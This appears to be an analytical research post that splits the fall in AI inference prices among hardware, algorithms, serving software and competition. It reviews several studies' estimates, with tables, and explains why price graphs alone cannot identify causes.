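The comparison overstates the advantage for anyone outside Google, because Epoch AI uses Google's own cost, while customers who rent the chips also pay Google's margin. Chips that can do the same amount of arithmetic may also differ in inference performance, for the reasons that led Epoch AI to build its index.

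More competition could reduce NVIDIA's margin. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter. So far, however, total supply has grown more slowly than estimated demand. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.

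### Electricity

Chips have also become more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the arithmetic they perform per watt doubled about every two years.

The H100 nearly kept up with that trend. It uses up to 700 watts, compared with 400 for the A100, and does 3.2 times as much arithmetic, or about 1.8 times as much per watt. Its memory bandwidth per watt is slightly lower than the A100's, so it may have saved little energy when generating tokens in small batches.

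Electricity makes up too little of the cost for these efficiency gains to explain much of the fall in prices. Powering an H100 and its supporting equipment costs 11 cents an hour, which is about 10% of SemiAnalysis' figure for the hourly cost of ownership and less than 6% of a $2 hourly rent. If efficiency rises by 40%, the same work takes 29% less electricity, which lowers the ownership cost by less than 3%.

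Efficient chips can save a provider more than this if they also reduce the cost of buildings and cooling, which depends heavily on how much power a site needs. They are worth more where power is scarce, but NVIDIA or the chips' owners can capture some of the extra value by charging more.

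## Studies that divide the decline among its causes

Based on specification sheets, a dollar buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing each year, while the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10. Chips therefore seem to explain only part of the decline. Several studies estimate that part or provide the figures to calculate it, and the results range from slightly below zero to about 60%.

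Because the causes multiply, their shares add up to 100% only in logarithms. Suppose the cost of an answer falls eightfold, with chips responsible for a factor of 2 and better models for a factor of 4. An eightfold fall is three halvings. Chips account for one of them and models for two, so their shares are a third and two thirds. For any other numbers, the formula is:

> share of a cause = log(factor for that cause) ÷ log(total decline)

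### Removing competition and chips from the price trend

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT give the most detailed split. They regress cost on score and date, and find that the total cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3× a year. They then repeat the regression with only open models to remove the effect of competition, because they expect those models' prices to stay close to the cost of the chips. For open models, the cost fell 4.6× a year.

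They remove the effect of hardware from this figure using Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. That leaves 3.2×, which they round to 3× and call algorithmic progress. The term covers every technical improvement apart from hardware, so it includes better models and better serving software.

These figures are enough to split the whole decline:

> 5.3 = 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition) × 3.2 (algorithms)

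The competition factor is the decline for all models divided by the decline for open models. The table gives the same split for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Cause | GPQA Diamond, factor per year | Share | AIME, factor per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.43× | 21% | 1.43× | 15% |
| Competition | 1.15× | 9% | 2.5× | 37% |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 70% | 3.3× | 48% |
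| Total | 5.3× | 100% | 11.7× | 100% |

The factor for algorithms is nearly the same on both tests, so almost all of the faster decline on AIME is attributed to competition. This may overstate the effect of competition. If markups had fallen 2.5× a year over the 19 months of data, they would have shrunk about fourfold, and a company would have needed a gross margin of at least 75% at the start to avoid selling at a loss by the end. Some of the decline attributed to competition may instead come from technical progress that the developers of closed models kept secret.

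### Which hardware factor to use

The MIT paper makes a small error in its hardware adjustment. It multiplies the decline by 0.7, as if getting 30% more computing per dollar made the same computing 30% cheaper. The saving is 23%, because 1 ÷ 1.3 is 0.77, so the paper attributes slightly more of the decline to better chips than its source supports.

Correcting the error has little effect on the results, far less than the choice of hardware measure, as the table shows. Competition's share of the decline is 9% for GPQA Diamond and 37% for AIME in every case.

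| Yearly hardware factor | Basis | GPQA Diamond: hardware's share | GPQA Diamond: left for algorithms | AIME: hardware's share | AIME: left for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Chips at release | 16% | 3.5× | 11% | 3.6× |
| 1.43× | The paper's adjustment | 21% | 3.2× | 15% | 3.3× |
| 1.49× | Chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 24% | 3.1× | 16% | 3.1× |
| 2× | New purchases since mid-2024 | 41% | 2.3× | 28% | 2.3× |
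| 2.7× | Capacity to run agents, per dollar | 59% | 1.7× | 40% | 1.7× |

The factor of 2 is defensible because most of the MIT price data come from the period when new chips were improving at that rate. It would apply if the cheapest host of a model always used new chips. For the whole stock of chips bought since 2023, the factor was only about 1.35.

The factor of 2.7 applies to agents with long prompts, so it is too high for short benchmark questions like those in GPQA Diamond.

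### How uncertain the MIT split is

The total decline is itself uncertain, with a 90% range of 2.4× to 11.5× a year for GPQA Diamond. With a hardware factor of 1.43, hardware would account for 40% of the decline at the low end of that range and 15% at the high end. For open models, the range after adjusting for hardware is 1.5× to 6.8×, calculated as if the hardware factor were known exactly.

The effect of competition is even less certain. On GPQA Diamond, the range for open models, 2.2× to 9.6×, overlaps almost entirely with the range for all models, so a competition factor of 1.15 is consistent with no effect. On AIME the two ranges are further apart, but they still overlap between 5.3× and 11.3×.

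The split also depends on which models go into the regression. The main estimates use only the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open model, the cost of GPQA Diamond falls by only 1.2× a year, with a range from a 2.4× fall to a 1.6× rise. After their hardware adjustment, the factor is 0.85, which, taken literally, means that changes in models and software made answers about 18% more expensive each year. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 0.93, which still shows no measurable algorithmic gain.

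The table repeats the split for GPQA Diamond with both samples.

| Cause | Best-value models only | Every model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 21% | 27% |
| Competition | 9% | 85% |
| Algorithms | 70% | −12% |
| Total decline per year | 5.3× | 3.8× |

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed or abilities that the benchmark does not test. This is a reasonable defense of the main sample, but the selection rule also biases the result toward a decline, because it removes new models that are worse value than old ones. For AIME, including every open model lowers the algorithms factor from 3.3× to 1.9× a year, which is still a clear improvement.

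Any exaggeration in benchmark scores, which Epoch AI suspects for distilled models, also inflates the algorithms factor. If the true decline for GPQA Diamond were 4× a year instead of 5.3×, hardware's share would rise from 21% to 26% with no change in the chips.

### Comparing old and new models on the same day

A study can also exclude the effect of better hardware without estimating how much hardware improved. A host that serves several models on the same day probably runs them on similar chips, so chips cannot explain much of the difference between their prices. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, compares open models with similar scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU. It uses prices of old and new models collected in May 2025, with July prices for the newest ones.

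The earlier paper grouped models by score and tracked the cheapest one in each group as new models came out. Measured by model release date, the price fell by 7× to 28× a year, with an average of 11.8×. A regression on all open models that scored between 40% and 70% gave a decline of only 3× to 4× a year. As in the later paper, following only the cheapest models gives a much faster rate.

This approach removes some of the effect of software along with that of hardware. A host can run an old model with the latest version of vLLM, so a software improvement that helps old and new models equally does not change their relative prices. The result therefore mostly measures progress in the models themselves.

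Some of the measured decline may have other causes:

- Cheap hosts stop offering old models. The team's later paper found that this raises the lowest price still available, which makes old models look more expensive than they were.
- Developers design new models for new chips, for example by storing weights in 4 bits. Part of the benefit of the chips then appears as progress in models.
- The prices are per token. A newer model that needs more tokens to answer a question looks cheaper than it is.

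Gundlach and colleagues also split each model's price into two parts:

> price per token = active parameters × price per active parameter

Distillation, overtraining and mixture-of-experts designs reduce how many active parameters a model needs to reach a given score. Methods such as speculative decoding reduce the price per parameter. That price fell relatively little for the highest-scoring models, which suggests that most of their savings came from using fewer active parameters. Prompt tokens got cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens. Reasoning models produce long outputs, so their costs would have fallen less than an average of the two prices implies.

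In their "capability density" study, Xiao and colleagues find that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every 3.3 months, and they cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar of chips provides doubles every 2.1 years. This means that the parameters needed fall 12.4× a year, while computing power per dollar rises 1.4×. Together, these rates would cut costs about 17× a year, with hardware responsible for 12% and models for 88%.

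That total would mean that software and competition contributed almost nothing to the decline. Xiao and colleagues report that the cost of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 267-fold from January 2023 to the time of their study. If that period ended when the paper was published in December 2024, their two trends together imply a fall of about 236-fold. Serving software and smaller margins would then account for only a factor of 1.1 over two years, but papers such as the one introducing vLLM reported much larger gains from software. This mismatch is another sign that the density trend overstates the savings from better models.

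### Du's unexplained residual

Du reaches the most extreme conclusion, that hardware contributed −0.9% of the fall in costs and an unexplained residual contributed 103.7%. The calculation follows a method that the economist Robert Solow introduced in 1957 to study economic growth:

> output = technology × f(capital, labor, energy)

Output here is the number of tokens a provider produces per second at a given quality. Capital is the GPUs, and labor is the engineers who improve the models and software. Economists can measure these inputs but can't measure technology directly, so they calculate how much growth the inputs explain and attribute the rest, called the residual, to technology. For example, if output grows tenfold and extra inputs explain a factor of two, the residual is a factor of five.

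Du's residual includes everything not explained by the inputs, which means better models and software, but also changes in margins, subsidies, and errors in the data. Du treats the large residual as confirmation that software and model design drove the decline, but the calculation cannot support that conclusion. Du also argues that competition sped up the decline after May 2024, and any effect of competition on prices would be in the residual too.

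The negative figure for hardware is hard to believe, because chips improved substantially on nearly every measure of performance per dollar. Du measures a 600-fold price fall from GPT-3 in June 2020 to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. If the shares divide the logarithm of that fall, −0.9% means that hardware changes made tokens about 6% more expensive over the period.

The paper does not explain how Du built the hardware variable. It gives no formula or table for the split, and the data it describes do not include a series of chip prices or rents. The variable may track the price of a GPU but not its speed. In that case, hardware would appear to raise costs because an H100 costs more than an A100, and the extra work the H100 does would be counted in the residual.

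If performance per dollar instead improved by 30% a year, chips would have cut costs about 3.4-fold between those two models' releases. On a logarithmic scale, that is 19% of a 600-fold fall, close to the MIT result for GPQA Diamond.

The two shares add up to 102.8%, so something else must have contributed −2.8%, but Du does not say what. The price data are also too scattered to support shares given to a tenth of a percent. They consist of 62 records that Du compiled by hand, and a steady exponential decline explains only 24% of the variation in the logarithms of the prices.

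### Splits based on energy

Measuring energy avoids the problem of margins, because a chip's electricity use doesn't depend on what the provider charges. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave about a million chat and reasoning queries to models that run on a personal computer or workstation. They divided the share of queries that each model answered successfully by the average power the chip drew. For each year, they paired the best small model with the best local chip.

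The last column of the table shows the average power that these results imply.

| Year | Model | Chip | Successful answers | Success rate per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 watts |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 watts |
| 2025 | gpt-oss 120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 watts |

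Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a 5.3-fold rise in the success rate per watt over two years to a factor of 3.1 from models and 1.7 from hardware, which gives hardware a share of 32%. The model factor is the rise in successful answers from 23.2% to 71.3%, and the hardware factor matches the fall in power from 293 to 171 watts.

Power is a poor guide to cost because it leaves out time. If two chips both draw 200 watts but one finishes in half the time, the faster chip uses half the energy and can serve twice as many people. Energy per answer, measured in joules, accounts for this. By that measure the total gain is 18-fold, a 3.1-fold gain from models multiplied by a 5.9-fold gain from hardware, and hardware's share rises to 61%. For the same devices and models, hardware is therefore the larger cause when measured by energy but the smaller one when measured by power.

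The result per joule is the strongest evidence for hardware's role in any of these studies, but the test conditions were very different from those in a data center because each chip handled one query at a time. In a separate test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that processing 64 queries together on a cloud chip gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule. That gain is larger than their hardware factor, and a provider can get much of it from software and heavy demand. The study also leaves out the purchase price of the devices.

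The hardware factor may also include some progress in models. A model that uses fewer parameters for each token finishes sooner, so it saves energy on any chip. If the model factor counts only successful answers, as it does in the calculation per watt, this saving would appear in the hardware factor.

The 3.1× from this study covers two years, which is about 1.8× a year, and it measures how many more questions a model can answer. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for algorithmic progress, about 3×, is a yearly fall in the cost of reaching the same score. The similarity they note between the two figures is therefore misleading.

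#### Energy per Gemini prompt

Google's paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. This implies a figure of about 7.9 watt-hours for May 2024.

They attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. On a logarithmic scale, these are 90% and 10% of the decline. Together the two factors multiply to 32.2, which leaves a factor of only 1.02 for anything else. Rounding in the three published figures could move this remainder anywhere from about 0.95 to 1.10, so it is not a reliable measure of hardware's contribution.

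Elsworth and colleagues give hardware no factor of its own, and the 23× for models may include some of its effect. They attribute the 33× to software efficiencies, but they also list custom chips among the reasons for Google's progress. They explain that Google designs its models and chips together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the chips in use became 40% more efficient that year, in line with the long-term trend, hardware would account for about 10% of the decline and models for about 80%.

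The AI chips used 58% of the energy in 2025. The rest went to the host computers' processors and memory, idle machines, and overhead such as cooling. Doubling the efficiency of the AI chips alone would therefore have cut the energy per prompt by only 29%.

The largest weakness is how Google defines the median prompt. It calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and publishes the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. A small shift in traffic between models can therefore change the published figure greatly. Suppose a small model uses 0.3 watt-hours per prompt and a large one uses 3. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 45% to 55%, the median falls tenfold, although neither model has changed and the average across all prompts falls by only 15%.

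The study also does not hold quality constant. Google may have moved users to a smaller model that answered as well as the old one, or the answers to some prompts may have become worse.

Machine time makes up much more of the cost of serving a model than energy does, and the paper's emissions figures can be used to estimate how much it fell. Emissions per prompt from sources other than electricity, mainly from making the equipment, fell 36-fold, which Elsworth and colleagues attribute to each prompt needing fewer machine-hours. If these emissions per machine-hour stayed about the same, machine time for the median prompt also fell about 36-fold. The cost of serving that prompt probably fell by a similar amount, unless an hour of machine time became much more expensive.

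### A fast decline leaves less for chips to explain

Hardware's share depends heavily on which price decline a study covers. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13× a year since 2023, faster than the cost of computing ever fell. If chips improved by 1.49× a year, they account for 16% of that decline.

Zhu's quality-adjusted index of list prices fell by only about 1.7× a year. The same hardware factor would account for 78% of this slower decline, or 51% if chips improved by 1.3× a year. These shares assume that providers passed the whole saving on to customers. Chips could therefore be the main cause of the decline in average list prices, but they appear to be a minor cause of the decline in the price of the cheapest model at each score.

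Zhu also estimates that following the prices of existing models misses 86% of the decline, with a 95% range of 37% to 97%. Chips may account for more than the remaining 14%, because a provider that moves an existing model to newer chips can keep the old price and pass on the saving only when it launches a new model. Zhu cites research that found the same pattern in microprocessors, where the improvement came entirely from hardware. The list prices of existing processors hardly moved, and the gains in value came with new ones.

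### The estimates compared

The table lists the numerical splits. Only the MIT study separates competition from technical progress, and none of the studies fully separates models from serving software.

| Study | What it measures | Total decline or gain | Hardware | Other causes | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Cost of a benchmark | 5.3× a year | 1.43× | Competition 1.15×, algorithms 3.2× | 21% |
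| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | Cost of a benchmark | 11.7× a year | 1.43× | Competition 2.5×, algorithms 3.3× | 15% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Model size and chip value | 17× a year | 1.4× | Models 12.4× | 12% |
| Du | Token prices | 600× in under five years | Slightly below 1× | Residual 103.7% | −0.9% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, per watt | Success rate for the power used | 5.3× in two years | 1.7× | Models 3.1× | 32% |
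| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, per joule | Success rate for the energy used | 18× in about two years | 5.9× | Models 3.1× | 61% |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Energy per median prompt | 33× in one year | Not separated | Models 23×, busier machines 1.4× | Unknown |

Hardware accounts for less than a quarter of the decline in every split based on prices or model size. Most of the rest is attributed to technical progress elsewhere or left unexplained. Google's figures are consistent with this. Hardware accounts for more than half in only one result, which comes from devices that served a single user, without the savings from batching.

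The MIT study and Xiao and colleagues both attribute a small share of the decline to hardware, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Neither measured how much hardware contributed to the prices it studied. Both took an outside estimate of growth in computing per dollar, close to 1.4× a year, and compared it with a much faster decline in prices, so they were almost certain to find that hardware's share was small.

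## Why a price graph alone cannot show the cause

Prices do not show what made a token cheaper, so studies that divide the price decline among its causes have to take their hardware estimates from elsewhere. Prices plunged while companies were buying H100s, but almost every drop also coincided with a model launch, so the timing does not settle whether chips or models were responsible. It is also unclear whether chips, software and models have separate, measurable effects.

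### How researchers build the graph

For each benchmark score in its 2025 price study, Epoch AI fitted a straight line, on a logarithmic axis, to the models that had reached the score at a new low price. These are the models for GPT-4's score of 86 on MMLU, the general knowledge test:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | $66.21 |
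| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | $2.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | $2.19 | $2.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 | $0.35 |

The fitted line falls about 16× a year. On a logarithmic axis, the effects of different causes add up:

> slope of the line = log(chips) + log(software) + log(models) + log(markup)

The graph shows only the combined effect of all the causes. The line would look the same whether chips improved 2× a year and everything else 8×, or the reverse. Epoch AI did not try to model the causes. It names smaller models and cheaper hardware as well-known reasons for the decline, and it found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins contributed.

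### How much depends on the chosen score

Raising the MMLU threshold from 86 to 87 changes the measured rate of price decline from 16× to 36× a year. Both lines end with Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, but the line for 87 starts with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, so it leaves out eight months in which prices fell slowly.

The choice of benchmark matters even more. According to Epoch AI's fitted prices, the cost of matching GPT-4 fell about 16× a year on general knowledge, 37× on coding, 40× on science questions and 76× in a ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots. Companies could buy the same chips regardless of the benchmark. If chips made computing 1.5× cheaper each year, they would account for 15% of the decline on general knowledge and 9% of the decline in the chatbot ranking.

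Small differences in scores can also produce large drops in the lowest price. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the lowest price for GPT-4's score was $6.00 in late February 2024. A week later Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku at $0.50, a 12-fold drop. Haiku scored 33%, exactly the threshold for matching GPT-4. If it had scored one point lower, the lowest price would have stayed at $6.00 until mid-April, and scores on this test have a standard error of about 3 points. The threshold was also an assumption, because Epoch AI had no score for the original GPT-4 and used a later version's score instead.

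#### Starting with an expensive model

Every line on the graph starts with the price of a model that had just set a record score, because Epoch AI used record scores as its thresholds. If companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, as Roodman and Bye suggest, part of the later fall in price is that premium disappearing.

On the coding test, the measured rate of price decline depends heavily on which model comes first. GPT-4 scored 67 at $37.50 per million tokens. Three months later, a new version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 71 at $3.25. OpenAI was selling both at the time, so better chips probably don't explain the 12-fold price difference. Measured from GPT-4 to the last model on the graph, the price falls 78-fold a year. If the graph starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, it falls 23-fold a year.

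Starting with a flagship model can understate the price decline as well as exaggerate it. On MMLU, leaving out GPT-4 roughly doubles the rate of decline, because prices fell much faster after GPT-4 Turbo came out than before.

#### Keeping only new lows

The lowest price on this kind of graph can never rise, because a model that costs more than an earlier one is left out. The method also gives no weight to periods when prices do not change. Suppose the lowest price halves every quarter for a year and then stays the same for another year. The graph has no points in the second year, so the fitted line falls 16× a year, although the average fall over the two years is 4× a year.

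Gundlach and colleagues also left price increases out of their data. Most of these increases occurred because a cheap host had stopped serving an old model, so excluding them makes sense for measuring technical progress. But it would also hide any effect of chips becoming scarcer. If chip rents doubled and hosts raised their prices or dropped a model, neither change would appear in the trend.

A saving from better chips can also be missing from the graph. For open models that the developer does not serve itself, Epoch AI used the median price across hosts, so one host could install faster chips and undercut the rest without moving the median much.

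### Why the drops coincide with launches

The long MMLU series that starts with GPT-3 has eight price drops. Six occurred when a new model became the cheapest, and the other two were price cuts on models already in the series, GPT-3 and Llama 2 7B. Together, those two cuts lowered the price by a factor of 4.6, while the switches to new models lowered it by a factor of roughly 190.

The two price cuts are better evidence about causes because the models stayed the same. GPT-3's price fell from $60 to $20 by September 2022, when NVIDIA had barely begun selling the H100. The H100 therefore cannot explain much of that cut, but better software, a lower margin or a move to A100s could.

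Zhu's quality-adjusted index has the same pattern. Its three largest drops were in February, May and September 2025. In those months, models that were already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.2%. Leaving out newly released models removed the entire September drop, 86% of the May drop and 57% of the February drop.

A price drop that coincides with a new model may come from better chips, because a provider can keep the saving from new chips until it launches its next model. If it installs the chips in January and cuts its price at a September launch, the graph shows the drop in September, although the chips produced the whole saving eight months earlier.

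Zhu's index had its largest drop in September 2025. Zhu's calculation attributes 43% of that drop to GPT-5 nano and another 21% to GPT-5 mini, two small models that OpenAI had just released. But Epoch AI's sales data show that spending on NVIDIA's GB300 also rose that quarter, from $9.4 billion to $23.4 billion, so someone looking only at dates could mistakenly credit the GB300.

### The H100 and the plunge of 2023 and 2024

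The strongest argument from timing is that the H100 spread through data centers while the price of GPT-4-level performance fell sharply. The table shows the MMLU prices alongside Epoch AI's chip sales data, with performance per dollar again relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Spending on the H100 and H200 | Performance per dollar, all AI chips bought | Lowest price for 86 on MMLU, end of quarter |
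|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | $1.8 billion | 0.92 | $37.50 |
| Last quarter of 2023 | $13.4 billion | 0.89 | $15.00 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $18.9 billion | 0.98 | $2.19 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $19.6 billion | 1.29 | $2.19 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $8.7 billion | 1.60 | $0.18 |

From early 2023 to mid-2024, quarterly spending on these chips rose 10-fold and the price fell 17-fold. These two trends don't show that better chips caused the price to fall, because spending reflects how many chips companies bought, not how cheaply each chip produces tokens. If a company buys ten times as many chips at the same performance per dollar, its capacity and costs both rise tenfold, so each token costs the same. Over those five quarters, performance per dollar rose by only about 6%.

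Cheaper tokens may also have caused some of the spending on chips, because customers use more tokens when prices fall and providers need more chips to serve them. Companies also bought many H100s to train models, so the spending figures do not show how many chips served customers.

In the second half of 2024, chip performance per dollar rose by almost a third, but the price of reaching this score did not change. The price then fell 12-fold in early 2025, as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips overtook the H100 in sales. But Gemini 2.0 Flash set the new low, and Google probably served it on its own chips, so Blackwell is unlikely to explain the drop.

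Flat performance per dollar does not prove that the H100 contributed nothing, because the measure leaves out the savings from using 8-bit numbers. The delay between buying a chip and using it also varies, so an analyst who can assume any delay can match almost any chip to almost any fall in price.

### When two improvements depend on each other

Better data on dates would not fully solve the problem, because the value of a chip depends on the software and model it runs. Suppose an old chip with old software produces one unit of output per dollar:

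| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 1 | 2 |
| New chip | 3 | 12 |

If the two gains were independent, the new chip and new software together would produce 2 × 3 = 6 units. They produce 12 because each makes the other more useful.

The chip's contribution depends on which change comes first. If the provider installs the new chip first, the chip triples output and the software then quadruples it. If the provider changes the software first, the software doubles output and the chip then multiplies it by six. On a logarithmic scale, the chip's share of the 12-fold gain is 44% in the first case and 72% in the second.

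One solution is to average the results from the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. It gives the chip 58% of the gain, or about 4.2×, and the software 42%, or about 2.8×. This is a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't measure what the chip did. Another option is to write the gain as 3 × 2 × 2 and leave the last factor as a joint effect.

The useful figure depends on the decision. Buying the new chip should raise output 6× for a provider that already has the new software, but 3× for one that must keep the old software. Removing the chip from a system that has both would cut output 6-fold, and removing the software would cut it 4-fold. People who consider either one essential can therefore both be right.

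#### The same chip in a server and in a rack

Patel and colleagues, for example, compared an eight-chip B200 server with a 72-chip GB200 rack, both running DeepSeek R1. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in the rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens per second, where the batches are small enough to fit on eight chips, the rack had almost no advantage, and its tokens cost more.

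The threefold gain therefore depends on the model, the software and the chosen speed as well as on the links. For example, if the software could use only eight chips at a time, the rack would behave much like nine separate servers.

It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the hardware, and that share also changes as the software improves. Patel and colleagues found that the GB200's maximum throughput rose 20% in a little over a month, with no change in the chips.

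Improvements can also interfere with each other. AMD's MI355X performed about as well as the B200 when both used 8-bit numbers and separate chips for prompts and answers. It also did reasonably well with 4-bit numbers on one server. But when it used both 4-bit numbers and separate chips, it did worse at higher speeds than it had on one server. SemiAnalysis' calculations suggest that the combination should have been faster, so Patel and colleagues blame AMD's software. Multiplying the gains from separate tests would have greatly overestimated the combined gain.

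#### Who gets credit for 4-bit numbers?

The move to 4-bit numbers raises the same problem. In tests by Patel and colleagues, it increased the GB300's largest advantage over the H100 from 65-fold to 100-fold, a factor of roughly 1.5, although the two maximums may occur at different speeds.

This factor of 1.5 could count as progress in chips, software or models, depending on the starting point. Blackwell can do 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 cannot, but the gain also requires suitable software and a model that tolerates 4-bit numbers. Using 4-bit numbers also saves memory on an H100.

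Specification sheets do not show the cause either. On paper, the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 with 4-bit numbers and no faster with 8-bit ones. Patel and colleagues measured it as up to 1.1 times as fast at 4 bits and up to 1.5 times as fast at 8 bits. They suggest that the software for the new chip was not yet fully optimized.

Controlled tests can separate some effects by changing one part of a system and keeping the rest the same. Price records rarely allow this, because chips, software and models all improved over the same years. When the gain from one improvement depends on the others, even a perfect set of tests gives a range for the chip's contribution, unless everyone agrees on the order in which to count the improvements.

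### Setting a limit on what chips could have done

A price graph can still be useful when combined with hardware tests. Dividing the total fall in price by the largest plausible gain from chips gives the smallest price drop that other causes must explain.

Roodman and Bye, for example, found a 725-fold fall in price between the OpenAI model they call o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The largest gain per dollar that Patel and colleagues measured between Hopper and Blackwell systems was much smaller, at 65×, and at a more ordinary speed it was about 10×. The table also includes a figure of 5×, which is close to what SemiAnalysis found when it compared the H100 with the GB200 on the smaller model gpt-oss 120B.

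| Assumed gain per dollar from chips | Factor left for other causes | Chips' share of the fall, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 65× | 11× | 63% |
| 10× | 73× | 35% |
| 5× | 145× | 24% |

Even the most generous estimate of the gain from chips, 65×, leaves a price drop of about 11× unexplained. That estimate attributes joint gains entirely to chips, including those from 4-bit numbers and from software that spreads a model over a rack. It also comes from a very large model running at a speed that is hard for the H100. Luna is the smallest model in its family, so the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth.

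However, the limit is too high to show that chips played a minor part. A 65× gain from chips would account for more than half of the fall. The true limit could also be higher, because 65× is only the largest gain in one set of tests.

If chips account for a 65-fold gain, a factor of about 11 remains from the 725-fold figure. OpenAI's fivefold price cut for Luna may explain much of that remainder if the figure includes it, because the cut came too soon after launch for OpenAI to have replaced many of its chips. A factor of only about 2.2 would then be left for all other changes between the two models.

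The same test gives a much clearer result for the thousandfold fall in price from GPT-3 to Llama 3.2 3B, because even the most favorable estimate of the H100's saving, 2.5×, leaves a factor of 400 for other causes.

For Luna, better chips could have contributed far less than the limit. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which chips served either model or what margins the company earned. If OpenAI served both models on H100s at the same hourly cost, better chips contributed nothing to the 725-fold fall.
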